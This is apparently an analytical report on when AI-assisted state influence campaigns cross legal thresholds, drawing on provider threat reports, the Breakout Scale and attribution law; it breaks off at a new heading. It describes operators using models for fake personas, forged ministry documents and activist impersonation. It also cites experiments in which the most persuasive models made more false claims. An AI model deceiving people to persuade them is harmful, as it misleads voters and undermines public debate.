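# When does an AI-run influence campaign by a state count as hostile? Legal thresholds below armed conflict and the decisions of model providers

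## The legal categories below armed conflict and why the label matters

An influence campaign is an organised effort to shape what a public believes or does. It is covert when it hides who is behind it. Governments aimed such campaigns at each other's publics long before the internet. The Soviet Union had its "active measures", and the United States practised what it called political warfare through the Cold War. With language models, one person can now produce the comments, cartoons and invented biographies that once took an office full of people. Some rules of international law are relevant, but governments and courts developed them mainly to deal with armies, warships and support for rebels, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply to speech.

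OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) contains a plain example. The company had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked in the social media team of a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients. They asked in Chinese for English comments in the voice of ordinary Americans complaining that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. The comments appeared on X with pictures and links to genuine news stories about power prices. The users also had ChatGPT polish a work report that explained how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook and why to keep backup accounts. Hardly anyone engaged with the posts, and OpenAI put the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

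If the provincial governments did direct the work, they hid their role, invented citizens of another country and tried to sway that country's debate about its own infrastructure. The word "hostile" fits that well enough in ordinary speech, but it does not settle how international law classifies the campaign.

### "Hostile act" is a soldier's term

"Hostile" has a precise meaning in rules of engagement, the orders that tell commanders when their forces may fight. The standing American rules date from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released a partly redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The rules define a hostile act as an attack on the United States, its forces, or people and property the government has designated for protection, or any "other use of force" against them. Force that directly hinders the mission of US troops also counts. Hostile intent is the threat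 of imminent force. A commander who faces either may defend the unit immediately.

Both definitions depend on force, and fake accounts complaining about electricity prices use none. Even when conduct fits one of the definitions, that does not settle how the law between states classifies it. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US Army lawyers, explains that rules of engagement rest on political objectives and mission limits as well as on law, and can restrict a commander more than the law does. The military also uses "hostile" in another sense. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may attack its members because they belong to it, whatever they are doing at the time.

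The term "self-defence" causes a similar confusion. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* distinguishes a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack, which the UN Charter recognises, from an individual's right to self-defence, which comes from the right to life and from criminal law. If a soldier shoots back in response to a hostile act, that does not prove that the soldier's country has suffered an armed attack.

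Politicians use the phrase far more loosely, for almost anything unwelcome that a rival government does. It signals anger and perhaps prepares the public for a response, but it gives the speaker's government no new rights.

### The categories that carry consequences

In peacetime, the important question between states is which rule, if any, one of them has broken. The table lists the categories from most to least serious.

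| Category | What it means | Source | What the target state may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | The gravest use of force, such as an invasion | UN Charter, Article 51, and custom | Defend itself, with armed force if necessary and in proportion, alone or with allies |
| Use of force | Force against another state, including force too slight to be an armed attack | UN Charter, Article 2(4), and custom | On most views, countermeasures without force; on the US view, self-defence too |
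| Prohibited intervention | Coercive interference in matters that a state is free to decide for itself | Custom, as the World Court stated it in *Nicaragua* (1986) | Countermeasures without force |
| Sovereignty violation | A breach of another state's territorial or governmental authority without force or coercion | Custom, with support in *Island of Palmas* (1928) and *Corfu Channel* (1949) | Countermeasures without force, if the state accepts that the rule exists |
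| Unfriendly but lawful act | Conduct that a government resents but that breaks no rule | None: there is no breach | Lawful unfriendly steps, such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions |

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful step that a state may take against another state that has wronged it, in order to make the wrong stop. If a foreign government's operation has breached a country's sovereignty, that country might disable the servers behind it, even though breaking into them would otherwise be a breach of its own. The lawful but unfriendly steps in the bottom row, which lawyers call retorsion, need no earlier wrong, so the target can take them in every row. Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, gave the American view while acting as the State Department's chief lawyer. He said that a state can always answer an unfriendly act with an unfriendly but lawful one, and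 that the answer to a cyber operation need not be a cyber operation.

Moving from the bottom row to the one above it permits the target to do things the law otherwise forbids. A government that picks too grave a label and responds accordingly breaks the law itself.

Under most published government positions, the data-centre campaign probably belongs in the bottom row. The posts caused no damage, did not stop any official from doing their job, and left American readers free to make up their own minds about power prices. The United States could impose sanctions over the campaign, but it could not claim the right to a countermeasure unless it took a much stricter view of sovereignty than it has so far.

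Governments draw the boundaries between rows differently. Many states reserve self-defence for the gravest uses of force, whereas the United States holds that any illegal use of force can trigger it, which nearly merges the top two rows. The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations, so it may place a non-coercive operation in the fifth row that Germany would place in the fourth. Visek notes that Brazil has some doubt whether customary international law allows countermeasures at all.

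Russia's Doppelgänger campaign could fall into more than one legal category. Its operators cloned the websites of *Le Monde*, *The Guardian* and *Der Spiegel* and filled them with articles meant to weaken support for Ukraine. Pijpers (2025), in *Disinformation in cyberspace*, places the campaign below the use of force. He finds that it breached sovereignty because it interfered with the political independence of the countries it targeted. He doubts that it was a prohibited intervention, because readers still had a choice, but allows that it could be one on a broader reading of coercion, which he connects with the British position. The sovereignty finding is also open to challenge. Governments that accept that sovereignty is a binding rule mostly look for serious harm or interference with governmental functions, and it is debatable whether misleading voters interferes with the holding of an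 election.

### Where the rules come from

The UN Charter is a treaty that binds every member state. It forbids force and preserves the right of self-defence, but contains no specific rules on propaganda. The rules most relevant to influence campaigns, those on intervention and sovereignty, belong to customary law, which consists of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Customary law binds states without their signing anything, but the limits of these rules are hard to determine because no worldwide treaty sets them out.

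Judgments of the International Court of Justice help to fill the gap. A judgment binds only the states in the case, but governments treat the Court's account of customary law as the best evidence of what that law is. On intervention they cite *Nicaragua* most, in which the Court held that every state must be free to choose its political, economic, social and cultural system and to form its own foreign policy. The United States, which lost that case, now cites it in support of its own position. Neither *Nicaragua* nor *Corfu Channel*, which arose from mines that damaged British warships off Albania, was about propaganda aimed at another country's voters, so lawyers have to reason by analogy.

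National positions, in which governments explain how they read the law for cyber operations, are a newer source of evidence. They grew out of a debate at the United Nations, where Russia proposed in 1998 a new legal regime for what it called an information weapon. A UN group of government experts concluded in 2013 that existing international law applied, the General Assembly endorsed the conclusion, and a further report in 2015 urged states to work out common understandings. By 2024, on Visek's count, more than thirty states had published their views, and the African Union had adopted a common position for its 55 members. ComplexDiscovery, a trade news site, reported that 17 NATO allies had individual positions in early 2026.

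A national position is one government's view of what the law is, not law itself. If enough governments hold the same view and act accordingly, it becomes customary law. Most of the positions were written with hacking in mind, and only a few discuss disinformation at any length. The 2015 report added eleven norms of responsible behaviour for states, but these are voluntary.

The *Tallinn Manual* is a set of numbered rules with commentary, written by legal scholars and practitioners under the auspices of the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn. People often quote it as if it were a treaty, but the centre describes it as a "non-legally-binding scholarly work", and it gives the views of the experts who wrote it, not those of NATO, the centre or any state. The experts set out to restate existing law, but there was little to restate where governments had not made up their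 minds. In the 2017 edition, for example, they could not agree whether a remote operation that causes neither physical damage nor lasting loss of function can violate sovereignty. The manual gains weight when a government adopts its reading, as the Netherlands did when it relied on the 2017 edition in its position on sovereignty. In 2021 the centre began a revision, planned to take five years, to cover what states have since said and done.

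### Four kinds of influence

An influence campaign can do quite different things to its audience, and the legal tests are sensitive to the differences.

Open propaganda is what a state says in its own name or through an outlet it is known to own. The Czech Republic has stated that the ban on intervention does not cover propaganda unless it breaks some other rule, such as the one against inciting genocide. Germany takes a similar position on sharp criticism. A target can still respond, as the European Union did in 2022 when it blocked the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik. Some journalists protested that the measure was hard to reconcile with free expression.

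Covert persuasion uses the same arguments as open persuasion but hides or fakes the speaker. The data-centre posts are an example, even though they linked to accurate reporting. An openly published article can also become covert if its attribution is removed. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes nine influence operations, including a commercial platform that Anthropic traced to an Istanbul firm. The platform had a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which republished material from Xinhua and Sputnik with the state attribution removed. Concealment does not by itself make persuasion coercive, though Pijpers argues that a state can impair voters' political choice by deceiving them so badly that they cannot make a fair judgement.

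In a forgery, the operator impersonates a particular person or institution. The Doppelgänger sites used the reputation of private newspapers. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic, also among Anthropic's cases, used original design files to produce fake communications from the country's defence ministry and gendarmerie. Forged orders of that sort come much closer to interfering with government functions than a cloned newspaper does, because officials and citizens may act on them.

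Obstruction of voting prevents people from casting a ballot or corrupts the count. Canada gives the example of a cyber operation that disables the election commission just before polling day and keeps a significant number of citizens from voting. Most governments that have published a view accept that interference of this kind could be a prohibited intervention. Words alone might be enough, since a false polling date, unlike an unfair cartoon of a candidate, can keep someone from voting. Germany's position is that a disinformation campaign could qualify if it significantly eroded trust in the political process, for instance by dissuading large groups from voting at all.

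Real campaigns mix these categories. The operation in the Central African Republic also put out daily radio content and kept files on opposition politicians. It makes more sense to classify each act than to look for one label for the whole campaign.

### Why a company that sells models needs the categories

An influence campaign can now pass through a model provider, a company that develops AI models and supplies access to them, before it reaches the social networks. Anthropic points out that it may see an operation while the people behind it are still planning it and writing the material. A provider doesn't need international law to shut down an account that runs fake personas, because its own terms forbid the conduct.

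A government that buys access openly is a harder case. In one investigation, Anthropic linked a user, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. A government could do the same work under a signed contract with a lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use the model for any lawful purpose. Whether the provider could object under that clause would depend on which row of the table the work fell into, and under whose reading. If it fell into the bottom row, the clause would permit it, at least as far as international law goes.

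A company may still want to refuse, and for that it needs a term that does not depend on illegality. "Hostile operation" can serve if it means a state's covert or coercive action against another state's institutions or public without that state's consent, whether or not the action breaks the law. The consent condition may exclude much of the Central African material, which favoured the country's own government. The operator prepared some of it for the president's spokesperson, so the government arguably welcomed it.

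Some people are uneasy about companies drawing these lines. WDBO, an American broadcaster, quoted the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun on firms that have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. The legal categories only partly address that concern. They give a company standards it did not invent, which let it tell whether it would be helping a customer break the law or refusing lawful work for its own reasons.

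The order of the questions matters because an early mistake undermines every later answer. Van Benthem's *Information Operations under International Law* observes that it is hard to establish the facts of these operations and assign responsibility for them, and harder still to show that a message caused a harm. The first step is therefore to establish the facts and identify the responsible state. The second is to apply the legal thresholds in descending order of gravity: force or armed attack, then prohibited intervention, then sovereignty and any other duty, such as those in human rights law. The result has to be checked against what governments have said they accept, and then against the sending state's own law, which may forbid what international law does not. The provider should consult its policies and the customer's contract only after these steps, when deciding whether to supply the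 model.

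## Step one: what did the campaign do, and which state is responsible?

A state breaks international law only if conduct breaches a duty the state owes and counts in law as the state's own. Lawyers call the second condition attribution. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of jurists that writes down and develops international law, set out both conditions in Article 2 of its articles on state responsibility. Whether a campaign meets them depends on its facts.

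### Five facts to establish

Investigators need to keep five facts apart: content, deception, target, reach and effect.

Content is what the messages claim or ask people to do. In Kenya, Anthropic found an operator producing posts that praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity tariffs, which is ordinary political opinion. In Bangladesh, another operator invented news stories. A campaign can deceive people about who sponsors it, who is speaking or whether a document is genuine. The Kenyan posts contained little that was false, but the operator wanted them to pass for the spontaneous views of ordinary citizens.

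The target is the people whose decision the operator wants to change, who may be millions of voters or a few officials. Reach is how many real people saw the material. Effect is what they then believed or did differently. People often take reach as proof of effect.

No single organisation has evidence of a campaign's content, deception, target, reach and effect. A model provider may hold the drafts, the instructions and sometimes the client's name, so it can have good evidence of the first three. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an operation once the material goes out. The social networks know who saw the posts. Evidence of effect has to come from surveys or experiments, if anyone has done them.

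### What AI changes

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations with audiences on six continents, involving accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The company picked its most notable cases, so they don't show how common each type is. It tied four to governments or their institutions: two to Russia, one to Iran and one to the United Arab Emirates. The other five belonged to an advertising agency in France, a technology firm in Istanbul, an Iranian opposition movement in exile, a supporter of Bangladesh's ousted Awami League and a marketer in Kenya.

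Several of these operators sold influence as a service. The Kenyan marketer used the same template to promote shops as to promote the minister. A client who buys a campaign this way can deny any part in it and doesn't need the skill to build one. An investigator may therefore find that the operator and the responsible party are different people in different countries, connected only by a contract or a payment.

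Operators also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build the organisations behind their campaigns. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions had it write operating manuals, sets of personas and planning papers for a ministry, work that Anthropic judged would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. The operation in the Central African Republic used it to draft employment contracts and score its staff. One person in Bangladesh generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Volume and good organisation are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be that a large institution, perhaps a state, is behind a campaign. Similarly, Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is responsible for hacking.

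Reach has changed much less. Most of the content that Anthropic traced drew little or no genuine engagement, and the largest real audiences came through state radio and television. This may be partly because Anthropic stopped some operations before they could find an audience.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on X under different accounts. One, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. This is only one batch, but the same model wrote the tweets at the same time, so account size explains the gap much better than writing quality does.

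OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese campaigns about American AI policy fits this pattern. Besides the posts blaming data centres for high electricity bills, OpenAI found a group of accounts it named "Tech and Tariffs". Their users asked for comments and cartoons that presented American tariffs as a bid to dominate technology, and specified that the cartoons show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. A connected network on X spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Hardly anyone responded to any of it. OpenAI compares the campaign to one in 2022 against Lynas, a rare-earths company planning a processing plant in Texas.

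The company was one of the campaign's targets and has a commercial interest in data centres, so its account of the motive deserves some caution. It does accept that the American debate is legitimate and that the operators took up concerns people already had. Foreign participation in an argument about power prices is not evidence for or against it.

### How far did it spread?

Both companies measure reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 and described again in a chapter for the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Nimmo now works for one of the two companies, as principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*.

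An investigator using the scale counts the platforms that carry the content, including newspapers and celebrities, and the communities that see it. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news or entertainment from the same source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Bots on Twitter that repeat a message and retweet each other, while nobody else does |
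| Two | Several platforms but still one community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began to share its videos |
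| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or prominent politician spreads it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presenting leaked trade papers that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a direct effect on events or policy | The storming of the US Congress on 6 January 2021, after sustained false claims of electoral fraud |

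Nimmo intends the categories more for single moments than for whole campaigns. One Spamouflage video about the epidemic in the United States was Category Two because it spread only as far as a cluster of accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures. Another was Category Five because Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to his 1.7 million followers. A campaign that runs for years is better described by its usual category and its peaks than by a single category.

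Anthropic rated one operation Category One, three Category Two, three Category Three and one Category Four, and gave the Russian state-media case no number. Some of these ratings are open to argument. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three because they appeared on several platforms, but it found no sign of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. That sounds more like Category Two on Nimmo's definitions. OpenAI rated the data-centre posts Category One because they stayed on one platform, although it also describes them as appearing on several. Differences of one step at the bottom of the scale matter little, but they show that ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

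A bigger limitation is that some campaigns don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and misses those that work through relationships or private conversations with an AI. The Iranian exile group in Anthropic's report used the model to impersonate a real activist and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know. Anthropic rated this operation Category Two. The testimony that the Emirati-linked operator ghost-wrote was meant for a room of diplomats at the UN. Anthropic's overview describes the testimony as delivered, but its account of the case leaves open whether it reached its audience.

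### Did it change minds, or an election?

Two sets of large experiments, both published in December 2025, measured how far a conversation with a language model can move political opinion.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers then compared their opinions with those of a control group on a scale from 0 to 100. The average persuasive conversation moved people by about 9 points, and the most persuasive set-up by about 16. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the person added little. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were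 false. Among participants surveyed again a month later, roughly 40% of the shift remained.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested conversations about real candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, around four times the effect researchers had measured for political adverts in 2016 and 2020. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, people who supported a rival candidate moved around 10 points towards the model's candidate.

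These effects are substantial, but the experimental conditions were very different from those of an influence campaign. Participants had agreed to take part, knew they were talking to an AI, and talked to it for several minutes. Someone scrolling past a fake account's comment on electricity prices gives it a second or two. Concealment might make a covert message more or less persuasive, but neither experiment tested this.

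A campaign can shift opinion without changing the result of an election. A foreign state might hold full conversations with 100,000 of a country's five million voters. If a 4-point shift means, generously, that 4 in every 100 of them switch from one candidate to the other, 4,000 people switch. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 8,000 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. That changes the result only if the margin was smaller. With a million conversations the margin would move by 1.6 points, which would decide some elections. Reach matters as much as persuasive power, and most known campaigns fail to reach many people.

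The calculation also ignores other influences on voters, such as rival campaigns, friends and newspapers, and the tendency of opinions to drift back. To show that an operation changed a result, someone would have to estimate how the same people would have voted without it. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, makes this comparison the test for any claim of influence and treats views, networks and shares as intermediate variables. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six methods for judging impact, including the Breakout Scale and one of its own. It found that all six involve some speculation, and that most do not clearly separate potential impact, inferred from online traces, from actual changes in attitude or behaviour.

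Investigators can usually establish what a campaign tried to do and roughly who saw it, but not how it affected an election. A legal argument that depends on proving the campaign changed the result will therefore nearly always fail for lack of evidence.

### When conduct counts as the state's own

The Commission's articles are not a treaty, but the General Assembly took note of them in 2001, and courts and governments rely on them. Four of the articles matter most here.

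Article 4 treats the official acts of state organs, such as ministries, army units and provincial police forces, as acts of the state, whether or not the central government ordered them. Under Article 7, this holds even when officials exceed their powers or disobey instructions. The state is not responsible for fake accounts that a police officer runs as a private individual.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company running a prison. It will rarely apply to an influence campaign, because posting comments under invented names is not a governmental power. State broadcasters are a harder case. State ownership alone doesn't bring a broadcaster under Article 5, so an accuser would need to identify a public power it was exercising, or else show that the state had told it what to do.

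That second possibility falls under Article 8, which applies to private people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". In the leading case, *Nicaragua*, the World Court refused to hold the United States responsible for abuses committed by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them, but even general control over a force that depended heavily on American support was not enough. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, including the help it gave the contras.

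The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). It held that a state is responsible for the acts of an organised, hierarchical armed group if it has overall control of the group, even if it did not order each act. The World Court rejected this test in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, saying that it stretched the connection between a state and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". In *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, Bayer (2025) records the criticism that effective control lets states hide behind proxies, and notes that practice since the attacks of 11 September 2001 has moved towards looser tests. Bayer considers that practice too inconsistent to have replaced the Court's standard.

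Bayer concludes that control is seldom provable for online interference. This seems right for loose networks of sympathisers, but a hired firm may be an easier case because Article 8 also covers instructions. If a ministry orders a company to publish a particular set of false stories, the order itself links the state to the stories, and nobody has to prove that officials supervised the writing. The instructions must relate to the conduct in question, however. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that a state which gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully. A contract to improve a country's image abroad would not, on its own, make the government responsible for documents the contractor forged.

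Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges and adopts conduct as its own after the event. The World Court did not attribute the militants' initial attack on the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 to Iran, but it held that the occupation became an act of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A minister who only praises "patriotic" internet users has not adopted their conduct, but one who announces that the accounts belong to the government and will keep posting probably has. Governments that run covert campaigns have good reason to avoid such an announcement.

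### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In the Japanese case, the question of which state is responsible depends heavily on one person's job. In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who became Japan's prime minister later that month. OpenAI described six parts to the plan, including negative comments about her, accusations of far-right sympathies, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents, and cheerful posts about conditions in Inner Mongolia. The model refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

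The progress report mentioned a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found it on X, on Blogspot and on the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no version of the video on one YouTube channel had more than four views. OpenAI gave the campaign no Breakout rating, but it would fall in Category Two because it was on several platforms and had no real audience.

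The campaign's content, deception, target and reach are fairly clear. Responsibility depends on who used the account, which OpenAI linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". If that person was a police officer doing police work, Article 4 applies whether or not anyone in Beijing knew. If the person worked for a contractor, Article 8 applies, and the accuser needs evidence that the police ordered the campaign. Reports written for police superiors would be good evidence. If the person was a private enthusiast who wrote as if they were an official, the campaign was not China's.

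Several pieces of evidence support the police explanation. The user's reports described about 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. They also mentioned a website, described as a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", whose name matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had connected to Spamouflage in 2024. In 2023, Meta had traced Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. However, much of the evidence is one user's description of their own unit's work, and people who write progress reports tend to exaggerate their success. One update did report weak results, with fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms getting over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI states that it can neither prove nor disprove all of the user's claims.

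A government with its own intelligence might fill the gap in the evidence by identifying the user. On the published evidence, attribution to China under Article 4 is more likely than not, but well short of certain.

### LKM and the missing client

Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency based in France, but the client has not been identified. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists, aimed mainly at readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which suggests a business serving various customers more than a group promoting a cause. Anthropic put the network in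 Category Two.

The clues to possible government involvement come from the network's coverage of the war between Congo and Rwanda. The network ran 318 articles about Congo, which Anthropic calls a heavy focus, though they are less than 4% of the total. They typically took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and on Rwanda. On 11 September 2025 several sites published nearly identical pieces on the conflict within three minutes of each other. Anthropic thought one or more customers with a stake in the conflict might be behind this, but could not identify them and found no evidence that any government directed the campaign.

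None of the four articles connects this conduct to a state. LKM is not an organ of France or Congo, nothing suggests that any law gave it public powers, and no government has adopted the conduct as its own. Under Article 8, suiting a government's interests is no substitute for acting on its instructions. Politicians, mining companies and patriotic businesspeople may all want the same coverage as the ministry. France isn't responsible for LKM's conduct just because the company is based there, although it may have a separate duty to prevent harm from its territory.

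The result could change if there were evidence of a contract with a ministry, a payment from its budget, or an email from an official listing the stories to run. Such evidence would support attribution under Article 8, but only for the stories the ministry ordered. Congo would not become responsible for articles aimed at Brazilian voters on someone else's behalf.

### From "state-linked" to legal proof

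A model provider can close an account without settling who the user works for, so the labels in its threat reports are not legal terms and can make a state's responsibility look weaker or stronger than it is. Anthropic calls its Iranian operators "state-aligned", which sounds weaker than "state-directed", but one of them worked for an organisation under Iran's Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance, so the legal case for attribution may be stronger than the label suggests. OpenAI thought the language of the "Tech and Tariffs" users was consistent with China's public security system but could not establish which institution they belonged to. In a surveillance case, Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the service. The company would ban the account either way, but a lawyer would have to decide whether to apply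 Article 8, for a contractor, or Article 4, for a member of the service.

Courts also require more certainty. The World Court has no single standard of proof, but in the Bosnian case it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide. An influence campaign is a much less serious charge and might require less proof. In *Corfu Channel* the Court allowed a state that could not gather evidence on another's territory to rely more freely on inference, as long as the facts left no room for reasonable doubt. A published threat report would rarely meet that test by itself, because outsiders usually can't check the records behind the company's conclusions, screenshots and list of accounts.

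Most accusations never reach a court, so governments judge the evidence for themselves. The UN experts' 2015 report advised that accusations against states should be substantiated, and that the fact that an operation came from a state's territory may not be enough on its own to attribute it to that state. A government that takes countermeasures against a state that was not responsible breaches international law itself. A government in doubt can still prosecute individuals, ask platforms to remove accounts, or take other lawful steps, even unfriendly ones.

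In 2024, a little-known candidate won the first round of Romania's presidential election after new accounts promoted him on TikTok in coordinated waves. The Constitutional Court annulled the election because of foreign interference. Bayer points out that no published evidence established a chain of command to any state and that no state had adopted the campaign, so it could not be attributed to one under Articles 8 and 11. The court could protect the election under Romania's constitution without attribution, but Romania would have needed attribution to take countermeasures against a foreign government.

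Attribution is much easier when a government buys a model openly. If a ministry signs the contract and its officials write the prompts, their conduct falls under Article 4. If a contractor uses the model for the ministry, the statement of work may supply the instructions that Article 8 requires. The provider may then know more about who is responsible than the target state ever will, and the main uncertainty is what the customer intends to do with the output.

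## Step two: is it force or an armed attack?

Once investigators know what a campaign did and which state is responsible, they can assess whether it was a use of force or an armed attack, the gravest categories. Nearly every influence campaign falls short of both, but a few kinds of message might qualify.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". The Charter defines neither "force" nor "armed attack". CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a survey of the law and of government positions, recounts that the drafters considered extending the ban to economic coercion and rejected the idea. Political and economic pressure can greatly harm a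 country without counting as force.

### Arms, money and words in *Nicaragua*

The International Court of Justice (1986) had to distinguish armed attack from other uses of force because the United States' defence could succeed only if Nicaragua had committed an armed attack. The United States had mined Nicaragua's waters, attacked its ports and oil installations, and armed, trained and paid the contras. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaragua, which it accused of arming rebels in El Salvador.

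The Court reserved the term "armed attack" for "the most grave forms of the use of force" and judged gravity by scale and effects. A state that sends an armed band over a border commits an armed attack if the same operation by regular troops would count as one, rather than as a "mere frontier incident". Supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack. So even if Nicaragua's government was responsible for the arms that reached the Salvadoran rebels until early 1981, El Salvador had not suffered an armed attack. The Court added that the victim must itself declare that it is under attack, which El Salvador did only long after the American operations had begun.

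For the less grave forms of force, the International Court of Justice relied on the Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, a General Assembly resolution on states' duties to each other. It forbids states to organise, instigate or assist civil strife in another country when the strife involves the threat or use of force. The Court therefore held that arming and training the contras was force. The "mere supply of funds" was not, although it was an unlawful intervention. The judges did not explain the difference at length, but weapons and training contribute directly to the fighting, while money can also pay for food or offices. The Court found by twelve votes to three that the United States had broken the ban on force.

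If paying a rebel army is not force, neither is paying a firm to write comments under false names. But the Declaration lists "instigating" among the forbidden acts, so it does not rule out a state using force through words.

### A false banking scare

The first *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, published in 2013, extended the Court's scale-and-effects test to the question of whether a cyber operation is force at all. The Court had used the test only to distinguish armed attacks from other uses of force. Under the manual's rule, a cyber operation is force if its scale and effects match those of a conventional operation that would be force. The 2017 edition kept the rule, and governments including Germany, Australia, Canada and the Netherlands take the same approach. This approach builds on the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which applied the Charter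 to force by any weapon.

Operations that kill, injure or destroy clearly count as force. For other operations, the experts listed eight factors that they expected governments to weigh, but these are not legal criteria. The experts also said that the ban on force does not cover non-destructive psychological operations "intended solely to undermine confidence in a government or economy".

An invented case shows how the factors lead to that result. A ministry has a language model write 5,000 false stories over six weeks, all warning that a neighbouring country's banks are about to fail. Some savers withdraw their money and two branches close for a day, but nobody is hurt.

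| Factor | Meaning | The banking scare |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm the operation did, above all death, injury or destruction | Worry and lost business, with no physical harm |
| Immediacy | How soon the harm followed | It built up over six weeks |
| Directness | How short the chain was from the act to the harm | Savers had to read the stories, believe them and decide to withdraw |
| Invasiveness | How far the operation broke into the target state or its protected systems | The ministry published on open websites and broke into nothing |
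| Measurability | Whether anyone can count the effects | The banks can count withdrawals but not how many the stories caused |
| Military character | How closely the operation was tied to military action | A civilian ministry acted alone |
| State involvement | How close the state was to the operation | Very close, since officials wrote the prompts |
| Presumptive legality | Whether international law generally permits this kind of act | It does not forbid propaganda as such |

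Only state involvement points towards force, and it cannot be enough alone, because official press releases involve the state too. The experts regarded severity as the most important factor. The Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises the US Congress, likewise reports that the law on force does not prohibit propaganda or psychological warfare, and that such activities are presumed legitimate when states carry them out by cyber means. That presumption applies only to the ban on force, so the stories could still break another rule.

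If the scare brought down the whole banking system, the answer would be less certain. The Netherlands says it cannot rule out that a cyber operation with a very serious financial impact is force. Norway lists digital sabotage of a state's banks that causes widespread economic effects as a possible use of force, and Finland thinks the question needs more study. But a rumour influences the banks' customers and does not disable their systems as sabotage would. According to the CCDCOE, by 2022 no state that had suffered a non-destructive operation against its critical infrastructure had suggested it was force.

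### Messages that get people killed

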